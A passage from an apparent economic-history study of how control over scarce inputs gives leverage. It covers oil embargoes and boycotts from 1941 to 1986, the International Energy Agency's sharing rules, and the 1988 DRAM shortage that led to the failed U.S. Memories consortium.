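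The dispute matters because whoever allots steel has leverage over a shipyard only while the yard cannot get steel another way. If Landon-Lane and Rockoff are right, that leverage was already weakening when the plan came fully into force. The plan is therefore good evidence of how control over an input can direct a supplier, but not of how much it did so. The priority power continued after the war under the Defense Production Act of 1950, and GAO, the auditor for Congress, found that defence contractors with priority ratings suffered less than other firms in the shortages of 1973 and early 1974.

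### The American oil cut-off of Japan, 1941

In 1941 Japan could not do without the scarce oil it bought from the United States. Japan imported 90% of its oil, and 75% to 80% came from the United States, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The United States produced more than 60% of the world's petroleum, according to Defense Media Network's *The "Noose Around Japan's Neck"*. The obvious alternative source was the Dutch East Indies, but the Dutch, backed by the United States and Britain, had already resisted Japanese demands for concessions there.

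Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and wanted the oil, rubber and metals of South-East Asia. On 24 July 1941 President Roosevelt offered to guarantee Japan equal access to the raw materials and food of French Indochina if Japan agreed that the colony should be neutral. The next day Japanese troops moved into the south of the colony, from which they could attack British, Dutch and American possessions. On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, against the advice of his chief of naval operations. Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, an American army history, explains that the freeze left Japan without the dollars to pay for war materials, which amounted to a blockade once Britain and the Netherlands joined in. Roosevelt may not have meant to go that far so quickly. Roll, in *The Day That Lives in Infamy*, writes that Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary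 of state, cut off all American trade with Japan, including oil, while the president was out of the country.

Historians disagree about what Japan had to do to get its oil back. Record (2009) argues in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* that the United States demanded withdrawal from both Indochina and China, which amounted to giving up the empire. Akira Iriye, interviewed by Laurence Rees in *American reaction*, thinks that in August 1941 the implied condition was withdrawal from southern Indochina, or possibly all of it, and that China became an issue in the talks later, as Japan began to plan for war.

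Suppose, with invented numbers, that Japan's leaders would count giving up the empire as a loss of 60 and expect a war for the Indies to bring a loss of 50. They would put up with an embargo that brought a loss of 40 but go to war over one that brought a loss of 100. No embargo would make them give up the empire, because they expect to lose less by going to war. If the demand is only to leave southern Indochina, a loss of 20, they should give in as soon as the embargo brings a greater loss than that. So severe dependence produces a concession only when the buyer would lose less by meeting the demand than by taking the best alternative, and Japan's alternatives included taking the oil by force.

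Japan's position worsened with time because each month of waiting used up oil that a war would need. Admiral Osami Nagano told the Emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war, and he doubted that Japan could win a sweeping victory by then. Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the Planning Board, predicted collapse within two years and wanted a prompt decision on war or peace. The second test suggests that a buyer with two years' supply is usually in a good position to wait, but Japan's leaders saw their shrinking stock as a deadline for deciding whether to fight.

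Some Japanese leaders did favor concessions. Nagano himself advised abandoning the alliance with Germany and Italy and settling with the United States. The prime minister, Prince Fumimaro Konoye, proposed a personal meeting with Roosevelt in August. Washington replied that the two governments had to settle their differences first, which persuaded the army that the Americans would never yield. Konoye resigned in October, and on 1 December the government decided on war.

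Record concludes that the embargo "provoked rather than cowed Japan". American officials expected a weaker country to calculate as they did. Acheson believed that no rational Japanese could expect an attack on the United States to end in anything but disaster. But Record also thinks that war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941, given Japan's ambitions, and Morton's chronology gives some reason for caution about blaming the oil cut-off. The Japanese government had resolved on 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, to move south even at the risk of war with Britain and America. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto's staff had been planning an attack on Pearl Harbor since January. The embargo probably affected when Japan went to war more than whether it did. Even so, the United States controlled most of Japan's oil supply and failed to get what it asked for.

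### The boycott of Iranian oil, 1951 to 1953

Ten years later Iran had the opposite problem, with oil to sell and almost no buyers. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, majority-owned by the British government, had produced all of the country's exported oil. In the spring of 1951 Iran nationalised the industry and Mohammad Mossadegh became prime minister. The company withdrew its staff and tankers, and the large Western oil companies stopped taking Iranian oil. Anglo-Iranian also claimed that it still owned the oil and threatened to sue anyone who bought it. In 1952 the tanker *Rose Mary* put into Aden, a British colony, with a cargo for an Italian buyer, and the company went to court there and won the cargo.

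Iran's output collapsed while its neighbours expanded. The figures below are rounded, in thousands of barrels a day.

| Producer | 1950 | 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 660 | under 30 |
| Kuwait | 340 | 750 |
| Saudi Arabia | 550 | 825 |
| Iraq | 140 | 390 |

The three neighbours together added over 900,000 barrels a day, far more than Iran lost. Refined products were harder to replace because Iran's refinery at Abadan was the largest in the world. But other refineries processed more crude, and Europe was building new ones.

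The first test is whether other buyers are queuing, and in Iran's case they were not. The few companies that refused its oil carried and sold most of the oil traded outside the United States and the Soviet bloc, and Iran had almost no tankers of its own. Some small Italian and Japanese firms bought at a discount, but their ships could carry only a small fraction of the lost trade.

The boycott's members also had little to gain by breaking ranks, which is the usual weakness of collective refusals. Anglo-Iranian owned half of the company that produced Kuwait's oil and a share of the one in Iraq, so it earned money from the oil that replaced Iran's. The American companies in Saudi Arabia were selling more too. All of them had reason to fear that a successful nationalisation would encourage other governments to do the same. If Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had been unable to pump more, refusing Iranian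 oil would have left European refineries idle, and the first company to return to Abadan would have made large profits.

The boycott clearly denied Iran its market, but whether it could have forced a settlement on its own is an open question. Mossadegh rejected several proposed settlements over two years, then fell in August 1953 in a coup that American and British intelligence helped to organise. Some historians argue that lost oil income had weakened his government and set his allies against him, which helped the coup succeed. Others point out that Iran let its currency fall, cut imports and exported more carpets, cotton and other goods, and that the economy held up better than the company had expected. Historians also disagree about how much the coup owed to foreign agents and how much to Mossadegh's opponents at home.

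Anglo-Iranian did not get back what it had lost either. Under the 1954 settlement, a consortium ran the industry and split the profits equally with Iran, which kept formal ownership. Anglo-Iranian held 40% of the consortium, and American companies held another 40%. Part of the gain from a British-led boycott therefore went to firms that had supplied the replacement oil.

### The Arab embargo of 1967

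In June 1967 the Arab exporters tried the opposite tactic and refused to sell. War between Israel and its neighbours began on 5 June, and within days Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Iraq, Libya and Algeria banned shipments to countries they accused of helping Israel, chiefly the United States and Britain but also West Germany. At first, strikes and shutdowns stopped far more oil than the bans did. Egypt also closed the Suez Canal, which stayed shut until 1975.

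This briefly looked serious, especially for Western Europe, which got most of its oil from Arab countries. The United States bought very little from them and had spare capacity. For years, regulators in Texas and other states had limited output from wells to support the price, and when they relaxed those limits, American production rose by nearly a million barrels a day. Venezuela also pumped more, as did Iran, which had lost its own market in 1951 and now gained from the embargo.

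Shipping was the harder problem. The voyage from the Persian Gulf to north-western Europe is about 6,500 nautical miles through the Suez Canal and about 11,000 around southern Africa. At the same speed, a tanker on the longer route delivers roughly 40% less oil in a year. Freight rates jumped, and owners brought idle tankers back into service. Oil companies rerouted their cargoes, sending American and Venezuelan crude to Europe and Arab oil to countries not under embargo. Oil that Kuwait refused to sell to Britain could go to another buyer, whose usual supplier could then sell to Britain instead.

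The exporters soon found that they were losing money without depriving their targets of much oil. At a summit in Khartoum that ended on 1 September, Arab leaders lifted the embargo, and Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya agreed to use part of their oil income to subsidise Egypt and Jordan. Neither the United States nor Britain had changed its policy towards Israel. The disruption did some harm to Britain, whose government partly blamed the war and the closure of the Suez Canal for the devaluation of the pound that November.

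Historians give two explanations for the embargo's failure, and the evidence doesn't clearly favor either. One is that the West had spare wells and enough ships. The other is that the embargo was half-hearted, because Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had joined largely under pressure from Egypt's supporters and wanted to resume sales. A ban on shipments to particular countries can hardly work while exporters keep selling elsewhere, and the exporters never made a deep and lasting cut in total output. In 1973 they cut output as well as banning shipments, and by then the United States had almost no spare wells to open.

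## The 1973 oil embargo and the buyers' response, to 1986

Rising demand used up the spare American production capacity that had helped defeat the 1967 embargo. US crude output peaked in 1970 at just over 9 million barrels a day, while consumption approached 15 million, according to CSIS's *The Arab Oil Embargo*. That year the government loosened the quota that had limited foreign oil since 1959, and from August 1971 its price controls discouraged domestic drilling. Imports rose from 22% of American consumption in 1965 to 37% in 1973, as Resources for the Future reports. World output outside the Soviet Union grew by 6 million barrels a day between 1971 and 1973, and Saudi Arabia supplied almost half of the increase, according to Oil & Gas Journal figures. Most of the remaining spare capacity was in the Arab countries of the Persian Gulf, so the countries that could have replaced withheld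 oil were the same ones that might withhold it.

The oil market may have been less tight than it looked. Adelman (1990), in *The first oil price explosion 1971-1974*, found that supply exceeded demand in 1971 and 1972. He attributed most of the excess demand of early 1973 to buyers who expected higher taxes on oil and feared Saudi cutbacks. If he is right, buyers who stocked up were adding to the excess demand before producers withheld any oil.

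### The price rise, the cuts and the embargo

Prices rose before the embargo began. On 16 October 1973, ten days into a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, six Gulf producers, including non-Arab Iran, raised the *posted price* of Saudi crude from $3.01 to $5.12 a barrel. The posted price was used to calculate the oil companies' taxes, and the market price was lower, at about $3.65. The producers had opened the talks by asking for $6.02. They imposed the new price while the companies were still working on a counteroffer, according to the CIA's *International Oil Developments* (1973).

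The next day the Arab producers, except Iraq, agreed to cut their output, and to cut it by a further 5% each month until Israel gave up the territory it had captured in 1967 and recognised the rights of the Palestinians. The Oil & Gas Journal's *The 1973 oil embargo* (2005) points out that this decision did not include an embargo. The embargo followed within days, after President Nixon asked Congress to pay for arms for Israel. According to an archival account from the Middle East Studies Association (MESA), Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had dismissed Arab warnings about an oil weapon as emotion or domestic politics. The embargo covered the United States and the Netherlands and stopped about 98% of the 1.3 million barrels a day that Americans bought from Arab producers. It lasted until March 1974.

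Curlee (1983), in *The Impacts of Oil Disturbances*, gives output month by month, here in millions of barrels a day.

| Producer | September 1973 | November 1973 | December 1973 | January 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 8.5 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Kuwait | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Iraq | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Iran | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| United States | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
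| World | 57.5 | 53.1 | 53.7 | 55.5 |

World output fell by 4.4 million barrels a day, or about 8%, between September and November. American output did not rise. Iraq banned sales to the two embargoed countries, which had taken only 3% of its exports, and kept selling to everyone else. It needed the money, and it thought that general cuts would make enemies for the Arab cause. On 8 December the other producers announced a further 5% cut for January, but in January they raised output instead.

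On 1 January 1974 the Gulf producers raised the posted price again, to $11.65 a barrel. Phenomenal World (2023) argues that the price rises had nothing to do with the oil weapon and came from the weak dollar, ambitious development plans and fear of using up reserves too fast. This is convincing for the first rise, in October, which preceded the cuts and grew out of talks that had begun in September. It is less convincing for the January rise, because in December buyers frightened by the cuts bid $16.80 for Nigerian crude and up to $17.40 for Iranian crude. The CIA expected producers to use those bids to justify higher taxes at their meeting on 22 December.

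Adelman describes how the producers made the price increase from a brief panic permanent. They raised their tax from about $3 to $7 a barrel. An oil company that owes $7 on a barrel loses money if it sells for less than $7 plus its costs, so the price could not fall back to $3 even after supply recovered. Adelman thought higher prices in 1974 came from the producers' growing confidence as a cartel, since demand was weak and storage tanks were overflowing.

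### Could the exporters choose their targets?

Morris Adelman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicted in July 1973 that an embargo would have no effect. In *Regulation* (2004), he explained that tankers can change course, so an embargoed country can buy from other exporters, whose former customers can buy the embargoed oil. "A seller cannot isolate any customer", he wrote, so a seller's feelings about a customer do not matter. He said the embargo against the United States "never happened, and could not happen".

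In December 1973 the CIA compared the producers' rules with what the oil companies were doing. The figures are expected oil losses in the first quarter of 1974, as a percentage of expected consumption.

| Importer | If everyone followed the producers' rules | If importers other than the United States shared equally | The CIA's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Western Europe | 18 | 13 | 13 |
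| Japan | 6 | 14 | 19 |

The oil companies were sending Iranian and Indonesian oil to Rotterdam, the Dutch port that supplied much of northern Europe, instead of to Japan. Rotterdam should have lost 2.3 million of its 3.2 million barrels a day under the producers' measures, but it lost only 1.0 to 1.3 million. Japan, which was not under embargo, was forecast to lose more than the countries that were. The forecast was too gloomy because it did not account for the producers' retreat. Adelman later reckoned that the United States had done slightly worse than Japan and slightly better than Western Europe.

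*Oil Gaps, Prices and Economic Growth*, a preliminary paper by Adelman and Jacoby (1978), puts the fall in oil imports at 9% for France, which the producers favoured, and 14% for the United States, which they embargoed. The paper concludes that total supply fell by about the same proportion everywhere, but its figures suggest that France lost a larger share than the United States. The United States imported only 37% of its oil, so losing 14% of its imports cut its supply by about 5%. France produced almost no oil, so its supply fell by nearly 9%.

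Adelman's word "market" also doesn't show that a few large companies moved the oil by redrawing their shipping schedules. They could do so only because they controlled a lot of non-Arab oil. Curlee explains that they did not dare send Arab oil to the United States because they feared the producers would seize their property. If most traded oil had been Arab, or if governments had controlled the tankers, an embargo might have hit its targets much harder.

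Still, he identified a real weakness in the oil weapon. The producers wanted to reward governments that changed their policy, but they could not make sure those governments got more oil, and without that reward a government has little reason to give in. Buyers have an easier time, as the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *The Oil Weapon* notes, because when oil is plentiful a boycott can hurt one exporter and nobody else, as the companies' refusal of Iranian oil did in 1951.

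The producers could also apply pressure by limiting output generally. Shortly before the embargo, a CIA (1973) briefing distinguished an embargo aimed at the United States from a general limit, which might influence Washington through Europe and Japan. General cuts did not have to target particular countries accurately, but they relied on governments being frightened, as several were by November 1973.

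### What the importing countries conceded

On 6 November the nine members of the European Community met in Brussels because the Dutch had asked their partners to share oil. The partners refused, but all nine signed a statement calling on Israel to end "the territorial occupation" it had maintained since 1967 and saying that a peace settlement must take account of the "legitimate rights" of the Palestinians. The statement did not specify what those rights were or whether Israel had to leave all the territory. On 18 November the Arab producers exempted the Community, apart from the Netherlands, from the cut planned for December.

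Japan issued a similar statement on 6 November, and the next day Saudi Arabia and Kuwait declared Japan unfriendly. When the producers exempted the Europeans, the Japanese government nearly panicked. On 22 November it called on Israel to withdraw from all the territory captured in 1967, endorsed Palestinian self-determination and warned that it might reconsider its policy towards Israel. It also promised Arab countries up to $3.3 billion in aid. On 25 December the producers reclassified Japan as friendly.

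These statements suggest that the oil weapon worked, and many observers at the time thought it had. The political scientist Klaus Knorr later listed the episode as one of four examples of successful economic coercion. Licklider (1988), in *The Power of Oil*, tested that view by tracing the Middle East policies of five countries from 1967 to 1982. He chose countries that differed in how much Middle Eastern oil they used and how the producers treated them, and he interviewed officials and read the published record.

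Licklider found small policy changes. The Dutch foreign minister had recommended almost the same position in 1972, and the Netherlands had voted for a similar United Nations resolution that year. Britain was already close to the Arab position. Canada abstained on a Palestinian resolution it had opposed a year earlier, but it acted so quickly and quietly that it had probably already decided to abstain. The producers reportedly asked Japan to break diplomatic relations with Israel, end trade with it, give the Arabs military help and put pressure on Washington. Japan did none of the first three, and Kissinger does not seem to have found its pressure significant. Japan also didn't keep many of its aid promises. European governments refused to let American planes use their bases to resupply Israel, which Licklider considers the only change that might have gone beyond words.

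The United States was the country that could get Israel to make concessions, but the embargo's effect on American policy is harder to judge. Kissinger negotiated an Egyptian-Israeli disengagement in January 1974 and pressed Israel for concessions, and the embargo ended in March, partway through his talks. But Licklider notes that the Americans were already working on a ceasefire when the embargo began, that their basic policy dated from before 1973, and that Kissinger worried mainly about the Soviet Union. He concludes that American policy would have been much the same without the embargo. That is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, and the same events are also consistent with the United States moving faster because it wanted its oil back.

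He gives political reasons for the lack of change. The leaders who had made the old policies stayed in office, and no significant party in any of the five countries attacked the government for bringing on the crisis. Business groups asked for a more pro-Arab line but mostly failed to get it. Public pressure from abroad also shifts the question from a policy's merits to whether a country will let foreigners dictate it. All five countries were wealthy, though, so his findings may not apply to poorer importers.

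Over the following years all five moved towards the Arab position, at least in what they said. Licklider attributes this mostly to the wealth the Arab states gained from the price rise, which made them important customers for exporters in every industrial country. They appear to have gained more influence by buying than by refusing to sell. This fits the economics of buyer power, since the industrial countries went into recession in 1974 and 1975 and their exporters needed orders.

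The Netherlands asked its partners in the European Community to share oil with it as a fellow member, but they refused until late November, when the Dutch threatened to stop exporting natural gas. The threat to withhold a scarce fuel was one of several reasons the partners changed their minds.

### Rationing by law in the United States

American refiners had begun to drop small customers before the war. When petrol ran short in the spring of 1973, the big companies supplied their own outlets before independent filling stations and wholesalers. Because the companies could easily sell the same petrol elsewhere, these buyers had no leverage and turned to Congress. President Nixon signed the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act on 27 November 1973.

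The act ordered the president to control the price and distribution of oil. Suppliers had to offer each customer as much as it had bought in the same month of 1972, and a supplier that was short had to cut every customer's share by the same proportion. Farmers and some other essential users got priority. Refiners could pass on the cost of crude, but officials set their margins. The government set a ceiling price for "old" oil, which was roughly the amount a field had produced in 1972, and left "new" oil uncontrolled to encourage drilling.

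This helped small buyers, since a supplier could no longer replace them with someone who would pay more. But the rule allocated petrol by past sales, even where needs had changed. Suppose a supplier has 90% of what it sold in 1972, and two filling stations each bought 100 units then. Both now receive 90. If one is in a growing suburb where drivers want 120, and the other is on a holiday road where they want 80, the first has a queue and the second has petrol left over. Without the rule, the suburban station could have got the extra petrol by offering more money.

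The price ceiling explains why people waited. Suppose petrol costs 50 cents a gallon under the ceiling, but drivers would pay 80 cents a gallon for the amount available. A driver who buys ten gallons gains $3 and will wait in line if the lost time seems worth less than $3, so queues grow until waiting uses up most of that gain. Without the ceiling, the $3 would have gone to the seller as scarcity rent, but much of it was lost in the queues instead.

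Adelman blamed the queues entirely on price controls and allocation. There is some evidence for this, as Econlib records wholesale shortages and some petrol queues as early as the winter of 1972 to 1973. A commentary from FEE, a free-market foundation, compared the United States with West Germany, which did not control the prices of oil products. West Germany was hardly in an easier position, since the CIA had expected it to lose about a fifth of its oil. But a price ceiling causes a queue only when the market price would be higher, and the production cuts pushed the market price far above the ceiling. The long lines of early 1974 required both the ceiling and the cuts. The Dutch instead rationed petrol with coupons for four gallons a week and planned to let drivers sell the ones they didn't use, which would have let petrol go to those who wanted it most.

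The economic harm from rationing is difficult to separate from the harm from higher oil prices. Mork and Hall's *Energy Prices, Inflation, and Recession, 1974–75* (1979) estimated that the energy price shock reduced American output by 2% in 1974 and 5% in 1975. Those estimates are for the price shock rather than rationing, and national output does not include the hours that drivers lost in queues. Some controls remained for almost seven years after the embargo, until President Reagan ended them in January 1981.

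### Buyers who could not combine

The oil companies had already failed to organise a joint defence in 1970, partly because they feared American antitrust law, as Curlee reports. Libya demanded higher prices that year and first pressed Occidental, an independent American company with more to lose from nationalisation than its larger rivals. Occidental gave way, and the others followed. Algeria and Iraq also won concessions that year.

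Governments did no better at cooperating in the autumn of 1973. Britain refused to send oil to the Netherlands, blocked formal sharing, and opposed the oil companies' efforts to spread the loss with non-Arab oil. Each importer hoped that keeping its distance from the Dutch and the Americans would earn it better treatment. In January 1974 Nixon invited the main consuming countries to a conference in Washington the following month, but France refused to join the resulting common programme. Meanwhile, several governments sought their own deals with producers.

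Sixteen countries founded the International Energy Agency in November 1974. They promised to hold emergency stocks, at first equal to 60 days of net imports and later 90, and to share oil if supplies fell by 7% or more. Every member had to cut consumption by 7% once the loss reached 7%, and by 10% once it reached 12%. Members covered the rest of the shortfall from their stocks, in proportion to the stocks each had to hold, and those with more oil than the formula allowed had to pass on the surplus.

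For example, two members each use 100 units a day. Member A imports everything, while B produces half of what it needs, so A's stock obligation is twice B's. Their combined supply falls from 200 to 170, a loss of 15%. Each cuts consumption to 90, so 10 units must come from stocks, about 6.7 from A and 3.3 from B. A is therefore entitled to a supply of 83.3 and B to 86.7. If an embargo leaves A with 70 units while B still gets 100, B must give A 13.3.

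The International Energy Agency's oil-sharing agreement gave an embargoed country a legal claim on other members' oil, so members had much less reason to stay out of one another's disputes with producers. The agency insured its members against shortages, but it did not pool their orders, as the European Union's much later joint gas purchasing scheme did, and it never bargained with producers over price. In 1976 its members even agreed that imported oil should not sell at home for less than $7 a barrel, to protect investment in alternatives.

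The International Energy Agency's oil-sharing system had its first serious test in 1979, after the Iranian revolution cut the country's exports. The overall loss was below the 7% that would have triggered sharing. Companies and governments rushed to fill their stocks, and Japanese buyers, who had lost many of their contracts with the big oil companies, built theirs up to 90 days of imports almost regardless of price. Stocks help a buyer wait only if the buyer fills them before the shortage. By 1980 oil cost as much as $40 a barrel. When Iraq invaded Iran that September, stocks were already high, buyers panicked much less, and the price soon fell back.

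### Twelve years to a buyers' market

Spare capacity returned much sooner than low prices did. Adelman estimates that by the end of 1974 the producers had more than 10 million barrels a day of unused capacity, a third of their output. But the price stayed high because OPEC's members kept the surplus in the ground. Buyers could not threaten to switch sellers, since the other sellers were holding back too.

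Demand responded slowly. Adelman and Jacoby estimated that higher prices take roughly 14 years to achieve three-quarters of their eventual effect on energy use, since people have to replace cars, boilers and power stations first. If the same fraction *f* of the remaining adjustment happens every year, then

$$(1-f)^{14} = 0.25, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f \approx 0.094$$

About 9% of the adjustment to the 1974 price would have happened in the first year, a quarter within three years and 70% by 1986. The 1979 price rise started a second adjustment. Fuel economy standards for American cars also reduced demand for oil, and electricity companies switched from oil to coal, gas and nuclear power.

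New oil also came from Alaska, Mexico and the North Sea. Adelman (1992), in *OPEC at High Noon 1974-1981*, denies that the price rise caused this new supply. Companies had found the giant Alaskan field and the first big North Sea fields before 1973, which partly supports him, though high prices probably helped pay for developing them. Higher prices also reduced exploration in some places. Norway limited its oil revenue by restricting leases, and in 1977 Venezuela had no rigs looking for new fields.

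OPEC had to absorb all of this by selling less, and most of the burden fell on Saudi Arabia. The other members produced more than their quotas and left the Saudis to make the cuts. Saudi output dropped from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to little more than 2 million in the summer of 1985. Meanwhile, buyers had found that they could refuse oil at the official price and buy it for less on the spot market, where traders sold single cargoes. OPEC cut its official price for the first time in March 1983, from $34 to $29 a barrel.

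Late in 1985 Saudi Arabia gave up and announced that it would match anyone else's price. Its new *netback* contracts set the price of crude by working backwards from what refined products sold for. If the products from a barrel sold for $28 and refining, transport and the refiner's profit came to $2, the Saudis received $26. If the products sold for only $14, the Saudis received $12 and the refiner earned the same profit. Refiners could now run as much crude as possible without worrying about a falling price, and the price fell to around $10 a barrel by the summer of 1986.

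Buyers had therefore regained power gradually from about 1982, and decisively in the winter of 1985 to 1986. Without negotiating together, millions of them used less oil or bought it elsewhere, each for their own reasons, until the largest seller could no longer afford to lose another customer. Producers who had refused to undercut one another in the 1970s now had idle wells and bills to pay, so a buyer who threatened to leave could be sure that another producer wanted the order.

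OPEC took more than eight months to restore some discipline among its members, who agreed in December 1986 on new quotas and a price of about $18 a barrel. According to Resources for the Future, oil cost around $15 a barrel in early 1994, no more than before the first shock after adjusting for inflation.

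## The memory-chip shortage of 1988 and the buyers' company that failed

In the summer of 1986, memory chips were cheap, and American computer makers could choose among sellers who badly wanted their orders. Two years later, the same sellers had waiting lists. Several of the biggest computer makers then tried to set up their own chip company, which failed before it had built anything.

### How Japanese firms came to dominate memory

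One maker's DRAM does the same job as another's, so buyers care mostly about price and reliability. Makers spend heavily on research and plants, but each additional chip costs little to produce, so in a slump they are tempted to sell chips for much less than their full cost. Makers also had to hurry, because a chip with four times the capacity arrived about every three years and could wipe out sales of the old one within months.

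The large Japanese chip makers were electronics companies that used many chips themselves and were good at mass production with few defects. According to Irwin's *Trade Policies and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996), their share of the world DRAM market rose from under 30% in 1978 to 75% in 1986, while the American share fell from 70% to 20%. By the end of the 1985 slump, Texas Instruments and the much smaller Micron were the only American firms still making DRAM for sale. IBM made memory for its own computers but also bought chips from others.

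### The agreement of 1986

In June 1985 Micron accused Japanese firms of dumping, or selling abroad below the home price or below cost. The American government then opened its own case over newer chips and announced preliminary duties of up to 109%. Japan settled on 30 July 1986, just before the final rulings were due. Under the US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement, the Commerce Department set a minimum American price for each Japanese firm every quarter. This minimum was the firm's production cost plus an 8% profit, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Japan also agreed to monitor its firms' prices in other countries. A secret letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years.

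The United States had leverage over Japan, whose firms wanted American customers during a glut, and used it to raise the price that American computer makers paid. The computer makers had hardly objected. Many belonged to the same trade association as the chip makers, and they thought the threatened duties were a bargaining tactic. By late September the price of a 256K chip, which held about 256,000 bits, had almost doubled. The Los Angeles Times' *Impact of Chip Agreement Stirs Debate* reported that buyers nearly stopped ordering. They could do so only while demand for computers was weak. The price floors came down the next quarter, after American chip makers gave the government better cost data.

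Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had to keep chip prices up, so it pressed firms to produce and export less. It had no legal power to order cuts, but it could delay a stubborn firm's export licences. At first the firms evaded it. Chips stayed cheaper in Asia, and a smuggler could fit about 25,000 into the boot of a car, so a $2 price gap was worth $50,000 a trip. In February 1987 MITI recommended a 10% cut in output. In April President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods because he judged that Japan was breaking the agreement. The firms then began to follow MITI more closely. Clyde Prestowitz, an American trade official at the time, later wrote that his government had in effect asked Japan to run a cartel.

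### The shortage from the buyers' side

The cuts came just as sales of personal computers picked up. By the end of March 1987, Hitachi was taking orders for chips it would not make until the fourth quarter. Some customers ordered more than they needed, sometimes from several sellers at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Eases Production Curb on Computer Chips*. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang later modelled this behaviour, which probably made demand look higher than it was.

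The average contract price of a 256K chip rose from $2 in early 1987 to about $3.25 a year later, while buyers without contracts paid as much as $7.50, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shortage of Memory Chips Strains Computer Makers*. The article also reported that small companies suffered more than large ones because suppliers usually served the large ones first. The California computer maker AST Research raised its prices by 10% and told customers they could have a chip set for $5 in December or for $20 the next day.

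The newer one-megabit chip was scarcer still. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Chip Pact Backfires on U.S. Industry* (1988) estimated that customers wanted 310 million a year and that the world's factories would make 190 million in 1988. Tektronix, which put 45 of these chips into each of its workstations, was paying about $20 for a chip that had cost $9 to $10 the year before. The increase added at least $450 to the cost of each machine.

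American buyers suspected that Japanese sellers were punishing them for the trade dispute. Irwin thinks the sellers were more likely putting long-standing customers first, much as car makers reward dealers for past sales. Companies that had shopped around for the lowest price when chips were plentiful therefore went to the back of the queue. American buyers also paid three to five times the floor price, and far more than buyers in Japan, according to BusinessWeek's *Today the Chips, Tomorrow the Machines* (1988). Many of the sellers, including NEC, also made computers. They lost less by refusing a foreign computer maker than an ordinary seller would, because they might win the computer sale themselves.

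It is hard to say how much of this was the agreement's fault. Prices were far above the floor, so the floor was not holding them up. One argument for the agreement, in Tech Monitor, was that scrapping it would not increase the supply of chips. That was true of the existing factories, but Irwin points out that the output cuts had by then discouraged companies from building new ones. Japanese makers also remembered 1985. In Sieg's *Japanese rein in chip output*, a Hitachi spokesman said the company had invested too much the last time and would not do so again. Several makers were also having technical trouble with the one-megabit chip.

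Irwin draws a comparison with EPROMs, memory chips that hold programs, which came under the same price floors but did not jump in price in 1988. American firms had never left that business, and Japanese firms had a much smaller share of it. This suggests that the floors hurt buyers most where they had few sellers outside Japan, though demand for the two kinds of chip may also have grown at different rates. The shortage was very profitable for the Japanese makers. They made about $1.2 billion on one-megabit chips alone in 1988, by one analysts' estimate, and much of that was scarcity rent.

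### U.S. Memories

In June 1989 seven American companies announced plans to found a supplier called U.S. Memories. IBM, Digital Equipment and Hewlett-Packard made computers, while Intel, Advanced Micro Devices, National Semiconductor and LSI Logic made chips. Sanford Kane left a vice-presidency at IBM to run it. IBM would license its design for a four-megabit chip, and the first plant would start production in 1991. Members were to invest $500 million and the company would borrow another $500 million, according to Physics Today's *Transpacific and Transatlantic Alliances Emerge in Chip Industry* (1990). Kane hoped eventually to supply up to 40% of the DRAM that American computer makers needed.

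Members also had to promise to buy some of the output. A company that owned 5% of U.S. Memories would have to take 2.5% of its output, so if Kane sold all the shares, half the output would have buyers in advance.

The shortage was already ending. Delivery times had started to fall by February 1989, according to an index of procurement surveys by the market research firm Dataquest (1990). The prices below are for one-megabit chips. The June prices come from Physics Today and the December price from the Los Angeles Times' *Prospects Fade for U.S. Memories* (1989).

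| Date | Price | Progress of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| June 1988 | $40 | Trade associations consider a joint company during the year |
| June 1989 | $14 | Seven founders announce it and seek $500 million from members |
| December 1989 | $6 | Kane has pledges of $170 million and lowers the goal to $300 million |
| January 1990 | still falling | Members and prospects fail to raise $150 million |

In six months the seven founders did not attract one new investor. Apple and Sun Microsystems turned the plan down without reading it. Sun's chairman, Scott McNealy, said the company had contracts with suppliers around the world and did not care where its chips came from. Unisys refused too, and so did Micron, Motorola and Texas Instruments, which already sold DRAM and would have faced a new competitor. T. J. Rodgers, who ran the chip maker Cypress, threatened to sue if the venture ever competed with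 his company. Others worried that they would be tied to a supplier that might be neither the cheapest nor the best. The plant would also not reach full production until 1993, when the industry would be moving on to 16-megabit chips.

Kane cut the plan to a single plant, with $150 million from members and $200 million from Wall Street. In exchange for the smaller investment, at least 75% of the output now needed a guaranteed buyer. He was asking for a larger commitment to buy while chips were getting cheaper every month.

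On 10 January 1990, U.S. Memories met eleven companies in a Dallas hotel. Its chairman, Wilfred Corrigan, put up a board with two empty columns, one for the money each company would invest and one for the chips it would buy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chip Venture Lacked Money and Customers* (1990), the companies together could not reach $150 million, although the seven founders had pledged more than that in December. Only IBM and Digital would commit to buying a significant part of their chips from the venture. Kane announced the end of the venture five days later.

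Corrigan blamed Japanese suppliers for pressing their American customers to stay out by announcing price cuts, oversupply and plans for bigger plants. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Memories Folds Up, Cites Lack of Interest* (1990) reports that he offered no proof. A seller with too many chips would also cut its prices anyway. If he was right, the buyers got some benefit from planning a plant, even though it was never built. But their plan can't explain most of the fall in price, because the chip had already dropped from $40 to $14 by the time they announced the company.

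### Why buyers wanted a supplier only during the shortage

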